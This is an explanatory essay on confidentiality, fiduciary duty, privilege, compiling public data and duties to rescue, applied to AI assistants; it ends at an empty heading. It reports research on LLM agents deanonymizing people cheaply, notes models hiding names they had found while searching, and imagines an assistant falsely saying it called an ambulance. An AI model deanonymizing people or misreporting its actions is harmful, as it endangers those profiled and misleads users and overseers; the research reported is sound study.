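Many betrayals break promises that courts generally don't enforce, such as a friend's promise to help with a house move. Suppose a man takes a job abroad after his sister promises to visit their father every day while he is away, and she stops in the second week. US courts can enforce such a promise if someone relied on it and injustice would otherwise result, but they rarely treat family favours as legally binding.

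Betrayed lovers used to have more legal remedies. A woman could sue a fiancé who left her, and a husband could sue his wife's lover. US states began abolishing these suits in the 1930s, partly because people used the threat of a scandalous trial to blackmail others, and England abolished them in 1970. In most states, the man who left his bride at the church would therefore owe her no damages for breaking his promise. A few states, including North Carolina, still let a betrayed spouse sue the lover.

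Friends in the United States also owe each other no general legal duty of secrecy. In 1970, New York's highest court considered a case in which General Motors had questioned acquaintances of its critic Ralph Nader. The court said that people who confide in a friend take the risk that the friend will talk.

### Secrets in English and American law

English courts protect confidences between friends much more readily than American courts do. *Privacy's Other Path* (Richards and Solove, 2007) traces the difference to an 1890 article by two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis. Worried by gossip columns and cheap cameras, they argued for a right "to be let alone". American law then concentrated on intrusions by strangers, while English law developed the older idea that people who accept a confidence must keep it.

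The English test comes from a 1969 case about the design of a moped engine. A person who sues for *breach of confidence* must show three things:

1. The information was confidential, which excludes trivial facts and anything already public.
2. The other person received it in circumstances that implied a duty to keep it secret.
3. They used it without permission, to the detriment of the person who confided it.

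The test covers personal secrets too. Rosemary Stephens told a close friend, Anne Avery, in confidence that she had had an affair with a woman who was then killed by her husband, and Avery told a newspaper. In *Stephens v. Avery* (1988), the court recognized that a friend could owe a duty of confidence if she had accepted the information as a secret, as Avery had.

An American in Stephens's position could try two claims, both narrower.

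| | English breach of confidence | US public disclosure of private facts | US breach of confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be liable | Anyone who accepted the secret, including friends and lovers | Anyone | Mostly doctors, banks and other professionals or institutions |
| How far the secret must spread | A few people can be enough | Widely | A few people can be enough |
| Main limits | Not trivial or already public | Highly offensive to reveal, and not newsworthy | A recognised confidential relationship |

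Dana would probably lose both American claims, the first because three poets are too small an audience and the second because her friend is not her doctor. She might have a claim in England, but few people would pay a lawyer to sue over a remark at dinner.

English law protects secrets but not loyalty in general. In 1997, a court ruled for the actor Michael Barrymore against a newspaper after a man gave it details of his affair with Barrymore. Barrymore's wife could not have sued either man for the affair itself.

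### What makes someone a fiduciary

US law is stricter with fiduciaries. Balkin (2014), in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, describes their basic duties as acting with care and loyalty, avoiding conflicts of interest, and not using what they hold for someone against that person. Lawyers and trustees are fiduciaries because of their roles. Courts can also find a fiduciary relationship from the facts of a case, usually where one person relies on another who has invited and accepted that reliance.

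A user may depend on a chatbot in much the same way. But the law professor Nita Farahany, quoted in TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties*, said, "Your doctor has a fiduciary duty to you. ChatGPT doesn't." Software is not a legal person, so only the company behind it could owe such a duty. In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) think US courts are unlikely to impose fiduciary duties on developers under existing agency law. That law requires the principal to control the agent, and users do not control AI companies.

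There may be exceptions. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, argues that whether a fiduciary duty exists should depend on how a company markets and designs its system, how the system presents itself, and how people rely on it. On this view, if a chatbot tells a widow that it is her financial adviser and has only her interests at heart, those words could help create a fiduciary duty even if the company never approved them. This is a scholar's argument, not settled law, but if courts accepted it, companies would have a good reason to control what their chatbots claim to be.

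### Information fiduciaries and the duty of loyalty

Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, proposed treating many online companies as *information fiduciaries*. A company that deals with its users as a stranger owes them little beyond what its terms of service promise, and it can reserve the right to change those terms. An information fiduciary could not use its users' information against their interests, even if it had promised them nothing.

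Balkin thought the duties would depend on the service and on how much trust it encouraged, so a search engine's duties would differ from a psychotherapist's. He also thought they would survive a First Amendment challenge. A stranger who learns that a man is bankrupt may have a constitutional right to say so, but the man's accountant generally does not.

Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, gave the best-known reply. Pozen wrote on the blog Balkinization (2019) that the proposal was "flawed—likely beyond repair". Taking Facebook as their main example, Khan and Pozen made several objections:

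- Facebook's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, who profit from advertising that is often bad for users.
- Doctors need sensitive information to treat patients, but Facebook doesn't need to track people in order to connect them with their friends.
- Patients broadly understand their relationship with a doctor, while most Facebook users did not know that the company classified their interests.
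- The constitutional advantage is probably illusory.
- Fiduciary duties would distract lawmakers from the underlying problems, which are Facebook's market dominance and its business model.

The comparison with doctors works better for AI assistants than it did for Facebook. An assistant that helps someone understand a biopsy result needs to see it, and it gives advice about that person's case. The objection about divided loyalties is weaker for a company paid only by subscribers, which has less reason to act against its users than one paid by advertisers. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that healthcare and finance companies already balance duties to patients or clients against duties to shareholders. But Khan and Pozen's concern about market power applies as strongly to AI as it did to social media, and a duty of confidentiality would not address it.

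Richards and Hartzog (2020), in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, proposed a related rule that also covers design. A company would have to act in the best interests of people who trust it with their data and online experiences, to the extent that they have exposed themselves to it. It could not design its products or process data in ways that conflict with those interests. Richards and Hartzog thought asking for consent could not prevent manipulation, because a company that studies its users can also engineer their consent.

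This rule could have applied to the companion app that charged a widower for his chatbot's memories of his wife. The rule's main weakness is vagueness, since companies and users often disagree about what is in users' best interests. For example, a fitness app that nags people to exercise may be helping them or wearing them down. *A Concrete Proposal for Data Loyalty*, by Richards, Hartzog and Francis, presents a later model law that adds specific duties with clearer limits to reduce this vagueness.

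Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a duty of loyalty for companies whose AI agents act for consumers. An AI travel agent could not book an affiliated hotel without mentioning a cheaper and better-reviewed one. The company could use what it learned only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to other uses, such as advertising or training. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would forbid some disloyal conduct by agents, but it was still a discussion draft in August 2026.

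None of these duties would help a third party such as Dana if her friend typed her diagnosis into an assistant.

### What companies may do with conversations

No general US federal law requires an AI company to keep conversations secret. The company's privacy policy sets most of the limits, and the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken privacy promise as deceptive. Users may find it harder to enforce the promise themselves. After the September 11 attacks, Northwest Airlines gave passenger data to the federal government, contrary to its privacy policy. A court rejected a contract claim over the disclosure because broad statements of company policy do not generally create contracts.

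State laws add some protection. California's privacy law lets people opt out of the sale of their data, and some plaintiffs argue that recording a chat breaks wiretapping laws. Baker Botts' *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026) reports 30 chatbot wiretap cases in 2025, up from two in 2021.

In the United States, companies may use conversations for advertising if they disclose it and follow any applicable state law. In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the advertisements they see, though it said it would exclude topics such as health, religion and politics. EU law is stricter, requiring companies to have a legal basis for any use of personal data, and usually explicit consent to use health data for advertising.

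Even advertising that excludes sensitive topics can expose a secret. Suppose a man asks an assistant how to tell his wife that he has lost his job. Before he does, advertisements for debt advice start appearing on the tablet they share, and she guesses. The company told no one and followed its policy, so in most US states he would have no legal claim.

### Privilege

A *privilege* lets a person keep a communication out of legal proceedings. The attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. Judge Rakoff's ruling in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (2026) appears to be the first in the US on whether this privilege covers a person's conversations with a public chatbot about a criminal investigation.

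Bradley Heppner was an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After he learned that prosecutors were targeting him, he used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence, and later shared them with his lawyers. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording these conversations. Rakoff held that prosecutors could read them, for three reasons:

1. Claude is not a lawyer.
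2. The conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and to disclose data to third parties, including government authorities.
3. Heppner was not seeking legal advice from Claude, which says it cannot give any, and his lawyers had not told him to use it.

Heppner's documents did not become privileged when he later gave them to his lawyers. He also lost any privilege in the information his lawyers had given him by typing it into Claude.

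Rakoff said the first reason was enough by itself. The second is less convincing, because clients' emails to their lawyers keep their privilege even though email companies can also hand them to the authorities.

Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) warns against reading the ruling to mean that AI use automatically waives privilege. Rakoff suggested that the result might differ if a lawyer directs a client to use an AI tool. National Law Review's *Think Your AI Chats Are Private?* (2026) says it is also unsettled whether business versions of AI tools that promise confidentiality get more protection.

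Rakoff also rejected Heppner's claim under the *work product* doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation, because his lawyers had not asked for the reports and the reports did not reveal their strategy. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* contrasts the case with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which a court protected work product that a litigant had prepared with AI. Amiram Gil (2026) reported in the Israeli newspaper *Globes* that a Texas court had protected a ChatGPT consultation in a commercial dispute. Both were civil cases, and the federal rule for civil cases expressly covers documents that a party prepares for herself. Someone facing a lawsuit may therefore have more protection than someone facing prosecution.

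Some people want a new legal privilege for conversations with AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2025 that these conversations deserve protection similar to that given to conversations with a doctor or lawyer. People who cannot afford a lawyer may have nobody else to ask, and will get worse help if they leave out embarrassing facts. Ira Robbins, whom Rakoff quotes, replied that recognised privileges depend on a trusting human relationship, such as one with a licensed professional who owes fiduciary duties and can face discipline.

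A privilege also hides evidence, so one covering every chat would be hard to justify. Protecting only conversations in which someone seeks help that would be privileged if it came from a professional is easier to justify. But a privilege limits only what courts and opposing parties can obtain, and would not stop a company from using the same conversation to sell advertising. A company that wants courts to treat its chatbot like a doctor should accept a doctor's duty of confidentiality, including the exceptions that let doctors warn people in danger.

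### An assistant shared by a couple

A married couple, Leah and Marcus, use the same AI assistant to manage their calendar, bills and savings. Leah tells it that she will ask for a divorce in March, and asks it not to tell Marcus. The next day, Marcus asks it to help him put $80,000 he inherited from his mother towards the mortgage on the house they own together. If they divorce, he may not get all of that money back.

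The law would probably give the assistant little guidance. In some states Leah may owe Marcus duties as his wife, but no general rule requires the assistant to tell him her secret or keep it from him. An assistant bound only by law could do whichever suited the company.

The AI could betray someone whether it tells Marcus or stays silent. If it tells him, it breaks Leah's confidence, and she may have a good reason for secrecy, such as fear of how he will react. If it says nothing and makes the payment, it helps Marcus do something it knows he might regret, although he trusts it as much as Leah does. Refusing to make the payment without explanation could also break Leah's confidence, because Marcus might guess the reason.

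Lawyers who act for couples face the same problem. In a New Jersey case from 1999, a firm preparing a couple's wills learned that the husband had a child with another woman. The wife did not know, and her property might eventually have passed to the child. The state's highest court let the firm tell her that the child existed. Lawyers now often avoid the problem by agreeing with couples in advance whether they will tell one spouse what the other says.

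An assistant could do the same. It could tell both partners from the start that nothing in the shared account is private, or give each of them a private space and never pass information between them. The second rule would protect Leah, but Marcus would bear the consequences of her secret.

If nobody set a rule, the assistant should probably keep Leah's secret but give Marcus the advice it would give anyone in his position. It could tell him that putting an inheritance into a shared home can be hard to undo, and suggest that he see his own lawyer before paying. If he asks whether Leah is planning to leave, it should not deny it. It could say that it doesn't pass on what either of them tells it in private, though he may well draw his own conclusion. If Leah asks it to hurry him into paying before March, it should refuse, because keeping her secret does not require helping her profit from it.

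## Compiling public information about a person

People can lose their privacy even when nobody has revealed a secret. Suppose Ruth has left a violent husband and moved to another city. Her employer's website shows her photograph, a running club lists her race times, and her daughter's school announces that the choir practises on Thursdays at four. Ruth's husband asks an AI agent to find out what it can about her. The agent reads only public pages and writes a one-page summary, from which he learns where she will be on Thursday afternoon.

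Anyone may lawfully read each of those pages, and no single page would worry Ruth much, but the summary could get her killed. A government could do something similar to thousands of people at once by combining public posts about marches, union meetings and religious services into a list of likely opponents, with their workplaces and friends.

### How ordinary facts identify one person

Facts that each describe many people may together describe only one. Suppose an anonymous blogger lives in a city of one million. Over several months she mentions her sex, year of birth, occupation and district.

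| What a reader learns | Share of residents who match | Expected matches left |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 1 in 2 | 500,000 |
| Birth year | 1 in 50 | 10,000 |
| Occupation | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| District | 1 in 20 | 0.5 |

The last number means that, on average, half a person would fit this description by chance. The blogger fits it, so the chance that nobody else does is about 61%.

Multiplying the shares like this is accurate only if the facts are independent, and they often aren't. If the blogger is a lecturer and a fifth of the city's lecturers live near the university, as she does, the description fits about two people instead of 0.5. One more detail, such as a broken arm in March, would probably show which of the two she is.

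The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney calculated in 2000 that ZIP code, date of birth and sex were enough to single out 87% of Americans (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*). Philippe Golle later put the figure at 63%.

### Practical obscurity and the mosaic idea

People used to get some protection from the effort it took to gather facts about them. US courts call this *practical obscurity*, a term from the 1989 Supreme Court case *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. Journalists had asked the FBI for its summary of the arrests and convictions of Charles Medico, whose family's company was said to have won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. Much of that information was already public in local records, but the Court let the FBI withhold the summary because searching courthouses and police stations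 around the country is very different from reading one computerised file.

The ruling interprets an exception in the Freedom of Information Act, so it concerns only what the government must hand over. A newspaper that sent reporters to every courthouse could lawfully build the same file.

The *mosaic idea* is that a collection of information can reveal more than its parts do separately. In *United States v. Jones*, police in Washington attached a GPS tracker to a car used by Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner, and recorded its movements for 28 days. Although anyone on the street could have seen the car, a federal appeals court held in 2010 that a month of movements reveals things that single trips do not. For example, a stranger would learn little from a woman's visit to a gynaecologist, but could guess that she is pregnant if she also went to a baby shop a few weeks later.

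The Supreme Court ruled for Jones in 2012, mainly because the police had physically interfered with the car. Five justices also accepted, in separate opinions, that long-term tracking can invade privacy even in public places. Justice Antonin Scalia complained that nobody had explained why four weeks was too long. He had a point, since the mosaic idea sets no threshold for how many facts are too many. In 2018 the Court required a warrant for seven days of a suspect's phone location records, but did not decide whether shorter periods also require one. None of these rulings on police conduct restricts Ruth's husband.

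### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* covers private people too. It holds that people share information in a particular setting, such as a school or a clinic, and that each setting has its own norms about where the information may go. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists five things these norms concern: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared.

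Ruth's school tells parents when choir practice ends so that they can collect their children. When the agent passes the same fact to a man who wants to find Ruth, the recipient and the terms have changed, and this breaks the norms under which the school shared it. The fact was public in both cases, so its being public does not settle whether the agent may pass it on. The theory can also explain why some compiling is fine. A reporter who assembles a senator's voting record and donations uses them for much the same purpose for which the law made them public.

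Contextual integrity has trouble with new practices, which may not have settled norms, and with bad norms, such as a professional custom of never discussing colleagues' mistakes. Nissenbaum allows a new flow of information to replace an old one if it better serves the setting's aims and wider moral values, but people will disagree about when it does. Chen and colleagues found some of this disagreement in a survey of 60 people. Respondents considered an aggregated profile more invasive than the simpler facts behind it, but their answers on whether investigating public information invades privacy at all ranged from not at all to severe.

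### What US law permits

No general US law stops a person from compiling public facts about someone else. The tort of publicly disclosing private facts does not cover facts that are already public, and the First Amendment protects much collecting and publishing of information. Stalking laws generally require a course of threatening or harassing conduct. Some states also punish people for publishing a home address with intent to cause harm. Ruth's husband may commit a crime by going to the school, particularly if a court has ordered him to stay away, but asking for the summary was probably not one.

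The firm that helps him may be in more legal trouble. In 1999 Liam Youens paid an online investigation company, Docusearch, for information about Amy Boyer, a young New Hampshire woman he was obsessed with. Docusearch sold him her Social Security number and found out where she worked by having someone telephone her under a pretext. Youens drove to her workplace, shot her dead and then killed himself.

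In *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), New Hampshire's Supreme Court held that a private investigator must take reasonable care before giving a client information about a third person, because stalking and identity theft are foreseeable results. The court also held that Boyer's mother could not claim intrusion over the work address itself, since anyone could see Boyer going to work. So a company can owe a duty of care over a fact that was never private. The ruling binds only New Hampshire courts and concerns investigators, but a company that sells an AI agent for finding people would be doing much the same business. Such a company would be taking a risk if it assumed it could safely disclose everything its agent can read.

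*Data brokers* are companies that collect information about people they have no direct dealings with and sell it. Federal law regulates some of their sales. For example, the Fair Credit Reporting Act limits who may get a report for deciding on a loan, a job or a tenancy, and lets the subject correct mistakes. Many people-search websites avoid these duties by telling customers not to use their reports for such decisions. A 2024 law bars brokers from selling sensitive data about Americans to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In most states a broker may still sell a private person's home address to a stranger.

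The government also buys personal data. Police need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week of someone's location records, but federal agencies have taken the view that they can buy similar data from a broker without one. According to an official report declassified in 2023, US intelligence agencies buy large amounts of commercial data, which can reveal sensitive details about almost anyone. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never voted on it.

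### Europe's rules and California's deletion system

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person, including information that is already public. A company that compiles profiles must usually tell the people in them within a month. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined the US company Clearview AI €30.5 million for building a face recognition database from photographs on public websites.

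The GDPR does not apply to individuals acting for purely personal purposes, so it might not cover Ruth's husband. The company that supplied his agent could not use that exemption, and would need a legal basis for processing Ruth's data. It might claim a legitimate interest in providing a search service, but it would have to weigh that interest against Ruth's, and a tool that finds women for violent husbands should fail that test.

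Since January 2026, California residents have been able to use a state website to ask every registered data broker to delete their personal information with a single request. Brokers had to start acting on these requests in August, and must check for new ones at least every 45 days. But California's definition of personal information excludes much that is publicly available, such as government records, so the system helps most with data that brokers obtained from apps and shops. It does not require the school to take down its announcement, and it does not stop an AI agent from reading it.

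### What language models can find out

Practical obscurity depended on the effort needed to compile information, and language models reduce that effort. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a research survey, describes an early experiment in which GPT-4 inferred personal details from people's online posts about as well as human analysts did, even though the humans had additional information. Researchers have since tested whether models can also name the people who wrote the posts.

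Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave each edited profile to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of the users (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. The users had not tried to hide their identities, and the researchers acknowledge that most anonymous accounts would be much harder to identify.

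People who write more online are easier to identify. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues divided each user's posts about films into two sets and tried to match the two. With the method set so that nine out of ten guesses were right, they matched 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets, and 48% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

Real anonymous interviews are a harder test. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with people about how they use AI at work, after removing identifying details. A month later, Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific scientific works, which in some cases identified the interviewee. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, then examined all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. Scientists seem unusually exposed because they describe projects they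 have also published.

Wen and Li also built 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, so that they could check every answer. The best models named the right person in 47% to 48% of cases. Obscuring names, places and organisations gave little protection, as at least one model still identified the person in 85% of a sample of interviews that models had identified before. Telling the models to respect privacy worked better, cutting their average success rate on such interviews from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already come across it while searching, which a developer checking only the final answer would miss.

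Chen and colleagues started with known people, giving an AI agent only the names and institutions of 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. They claim more than 90% accuracy in under ten minutes for less than $3, though only GPT-4o, of the models tested, achieved both the accuracy and the speed. GPT-4o found about 70 facts per person in five minutes, 92% of them correct, but refused 30% of the requests. Human investigators took 18 minutes and found 15 facts, all correct. The agent's profiles would therefore contain about five false statements each, which is a separate harm if an employer or a police officer believes them.

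Far more public information exists about these scientists than about most people, so the results do not show that just anyone's personal information can be found for $3. But the low cost matters even at lower success rates. At $4 per attempt, a government could try to identify 100,000 anonymous critics for $400,000, and it could frighten the rest by identifying only some of them.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

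A 2026 lawsuit concerned whether an AI company should help with surveillance simply because it is legal. The US Department of Defense had been using Anthropic's Claude models under a special usage policy. *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, published by The Vanguard USA, summarises a court petition in which Anthropic says the department insisted in September 2025 that the models be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

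The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February 2026 that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that some of it may be legal. The government can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can now assemble these into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei thought the law had not caught up. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that he also accepted that the military, not private companies, must make operational decisions. He said the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use.

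The government's side has a serious argument about democracy, since voters can't remove the head of an AI company. If the army depends on a supplier that decides which lawful operations its product will support, that supplier has power that nobody elected it to hold. The lawyer Joel Thayer made a practical version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), written for a think tank that supports the administration. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a vendor reserving control over lawful military uses of a system the military relies on.

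This argument is stronger against a supplier that could interfere during an operation than against one that states its limits before signing. A government that dislikes the limits can buy from someone else. That reply would be much weaker if only one company made a suitable model, or if every company refused.

Other companies agreed to terms. In February, Elon Musk's xAI accepted the lawful-use standard for classified work, and OpenAI announced an agreement that allowed all lawful purposes. After public criticism, OpenAI added a term in March that bars intentional use of its system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data that the government has bought. The term covers the practice Amodei had described, though much depends on what counts as intentional.

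On 27 February, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they were cutting Anthropic off. The department then designated the company a "supply chain risk" under two different statutes, so the case went to two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair procedure. She also said the department was free to choose another vendor but had acted illegally by imposing much broader penalties, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*.

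The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, under the other statute. That law covers the risk that any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training restrictions into Claude as manipulating it. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on the company's conduct, whatever its motive. The department may therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, though the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

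On this reading, any developer that trains a model to refuse some lawful tasks could face the same designation if it supplies the US military. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed similar rulings since 2018. Both decisions so far concern how the government may treat a supplier, and they don't settle whether officials may buy the location records of a whole city and have an AI system compile a profile of everyone in it.

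## Failure to help or warn

A person can also wrong someone by doing nothing. Suppose a woman sees a stranger slip on ice, hit his head and lie still. She could call an ambulance in a minute, but she is cold and goes home, and he dies. In most US states she has broken no law. Under the *no-duty rule*, which English law shares, nobody has a general legal duty to rescue or warn a stranger in danger, however easy that would be.

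One example is the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Yania v. Bigan* (1959). John Bigan ran a coal mine with a trench that held eight to ten feet of water between walls at least 16 feet high. Joseph Yania, who ran another mine, came to discuss business, and Bigan asked him to help start a pump. Yania jumped from the top of the wall into the water and drowned. His widow claimed that Bigan had taunted him into jumping and then not tried to save him.

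The court assumed her claims were true and still ruled against her. It said taunting might count as negligence if the victim were a child or mentally impaired, but Yania was a healthy adult of 33. Bigan did not have to warn him about the trench, because the danger was obvious to both men. Seeing Yania in the water gave Bigan "no legal, although a moral, obligation" to rescue him, unless Bigan was legally responsible for putting him there.

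The rule has three main exceptions:

- Some relationships create a duty to help. For example, a railway must help a passenger who collapses on a train, and an employer must help a worker who is injured and helpless at work.
- Someone who causes a danger must deal with it. A driver who knocks down a cyclist can't just drive on.
- Someone who starts a rescue must take reasonable care and not leave the victim worse off, for example by carrying an unconscious man out of a busy bar and leaving him in an empty alley.

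Seavey (1960), in *I am Not My Guest's Keeper*, agreed that nobody has to rescue a stranger, but thought the court had failed to see why it mattered that Yania was there at Bigan's invitation. Many US courts now require businesses to help people they have invited onto their premises, so Yania's widow might have a stronger case today.

An AI assistant could trigger the exception for rescuers with a single statement. If an assistant that can't make calls tells a man with chest pains that it has called an ambulance, he may wait for help that isn't coming. The company behind the assistant could then be liable for the delay.

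### Countries that punish bystanders

Many European countries make it a crime to refuse an easy rescue. In Germany, a person who fails to give necessary help in an emergency can go to prison for up to a year if they could reasonably have helped without serious danger to themselves. In 2017 a court in Essen fined three bank customers between €2,400 and €3,600 for walking past an elderly man who lay unconscious in the lobby. France allows up to five years in prison and a €75,000 fine, and also punishes people who fail to stop a violent crime when they could safely have done so by acting at once.

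Germany also punishes people who learn of a planned murder and don't report it in time. They can meet this duty by telling either the authorities or the person in danger.

Vermont requires people to give reasonable help to anyone facing grave physical harm if they can do so safely, but the maximum fine is $100. *Rescuing the Hero* (Ashton, 2009) describes some movement in US statutes and court decisions towards requiring easy rescues, but the general rule that there is no duty to rescue has survived.

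### Singer's pond and the problem of limits

The moral case for easy rescue is very strong. In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. He said he ought to wade in and save the child, even though his clothes would get muddy. Singer argued that if people can prevent something very bad without giving up anything morally significant, they ought to do so. He thought distance made no moral difference, and concluded that people in rich countries ought to give much more to famine relief.

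Critics of a legal duty to rescue fear that it would keep expanding. Thomas Macaulay, who drafted a criminal code for British India in the 1830s, discussed a man who lets a traveller walk into a dangerously swollen river without warning him. Macaulay would have convicted a guide or an official posted there to warn people, but not an ordinary bystander. He thought a rich man who lets a beggar starve at his feet may be worse than many criminals, but he couldn't see how to limit a law against it. He asked whether a surgeon in Calcutta would have to cross India if nobody else could perform an operation.

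The American legal scholar Richard Epstein made a similar argument in 1973. If the law can make a man throw a rope to a drowning stranger, he asked, why can't it make him give a charity $10 to save a starving child? Epstein thought that once the law forces people to act at their own cost for someone else's benefit, it has no principled way to limit its interference with their liberty. *Against Samaritan Laws* (Melkevik, 2018) also defends the classical liberal view that the law should not force people to be altruistic.

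Ernest Weinrib replied in 1980 that the law could limit the duty to rescue to emergencies in which the rescuer faces little burden or danger. Rescuing the drowning child meets both conditions. World hunger is not an emergency in this sense, because it is a continuing problem that governments can address through taxes and aid, and the burden on Macaulay's surgeon is too great, since he would have to give up weeks of his life. Such a limit seems workable, since German courts have applied a similar one for decades without ordering anyone to donate to famine relief.

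### How often people refuse to help

In 2017 a group of teenagers in Florida filmed and laughed at Jamel Dunn as he drowned in a pond. None of them called for help, and prosecutors found no law under which to charge them. Such cases lead to demands for a duty to rescue, but the cases appear to be very rare.

The law professor David Hyman spent more than four years collecting records of American rescues and refusals to rescue. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Ordinary heroes abound, expansive study of U.S. rescues shows* reports that he found an average of 1.7 refusals a year, compared with 263 rescues in which people risked their own safety and 1,003 in which they did not. That is about 740 rescues for every refusal. About 100 people a year died trying to save someone else. Hyman concluded that Americans don't need a law to make them rescue each other.

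The true ratio could be much lower. Hyman counted rescues mainly from the records of organisations that give awards for them, and refusals from news reports and other sources. A woman who leaves a stranger on the ice when nobody else is around will probably not appear in the news. But even if he missed 99 of every 100 refusals and no rescues, rescues would still outnumber refusals by about seven to one.

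Hyman told the news site ATTN: that requiring people to notify professional rescuers is "much more defensible" than requiring them to help, because an untrained rescuer may die too. *The Case for a Duty to Report* also favours a duty to report over a duty to rescue.

### When the bystander is an AI system

Suppose a man has an AI agent sort the recordings from his doorbell camera. The agent sees his neighbour fall on her icy path and not get up. It could alert him or call an ambulance in seconds, but a law-bound agent would go on sorting, because neither the law nor its principal requires it to do anything else.

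Several reasons for the no-duty rule don't apply to an AI agent bound only by law. The agent can't drown or freeze. It has no free time or savings to lose by calling an ambulance, so Epstein's concern about liberty applies only to the people who own and build it. Hyman argues that a legal duty to rescue is unnecessary because people rescue each other by instinct, but his argument fails for an agent without that instinct.

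Macaulay's problem of limits is more serious for AI in one way, because a service with millions of users constantly encounters people in trouble. But much of the help they need takes little effort. If a user asks how to cook some mushrooms and describes what sounds like a deadly species, the assistant can warn him in a sentence. It can do this for every such user without using up anything important, so there is no need to limit the duty.

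Contacting someone other than the user is harder to justify, because an AI system often can't tell whether there is an emergency. The passer-by in Singer's example can see the child drowning in the pond, but an assistant that reads "I'm going to kill him on Friday" may be talking to someone planning a murder, a novelist or someone who is angry and doesn't mean it. A legal duty could also encourage AI companies to stop checking conversations for threats, so that they don't learn of any they would have to act on. Some opponents of rescue laws similarly fear that people would avoid beaches so that they never have to save anyone.

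### The duty to warn in *Tarasoff*

Psychotherapists faced the same uncertainty long before AI companies did. The California Supreme Court's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976) concerned Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a university hospital in Berkeley. According to the lawsuit, he told his psychologist in August 1969 that he would kill a young woman when she returned from Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. The officers released him because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her, and the psychologist's superior ordered that no further action be taken. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her in October.

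The court held that her parents could sue the therapists. People generally have no duty to control someone else or to warn those he may hurt, but the relationship between therapist and patient is an exception. A therapist who realises, or by professional standards should realise, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect the victim. That may mean warning her, telling the police or taking other steps. The campus police had no such relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff, so they had no duty to warn her, even though they had questioned him about the threat.

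Psychiatric organisations objected that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than they are right. The majority answered that unnecessary warnings were "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save, but said therapists should not routinely reveal threats, since patients carry out very few of them. Justice Stanley Mosk would have limited the duty to therapists who actually predict violence. California's legislature later limited the duty to cases in which a patient has told the therapist of a serious threat against an identifiable person.

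Justice William Clark, dissenting, thought the duty would increase violence because dangerous people would avoid treatment or hide their thoughts, and therapists could not help them. There is some evidence for this. The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that state laws requiring therapists to warn had increased homicides by about 5%, though it is hard to separate the effect of these laws from the effects of other differences between states.

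### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

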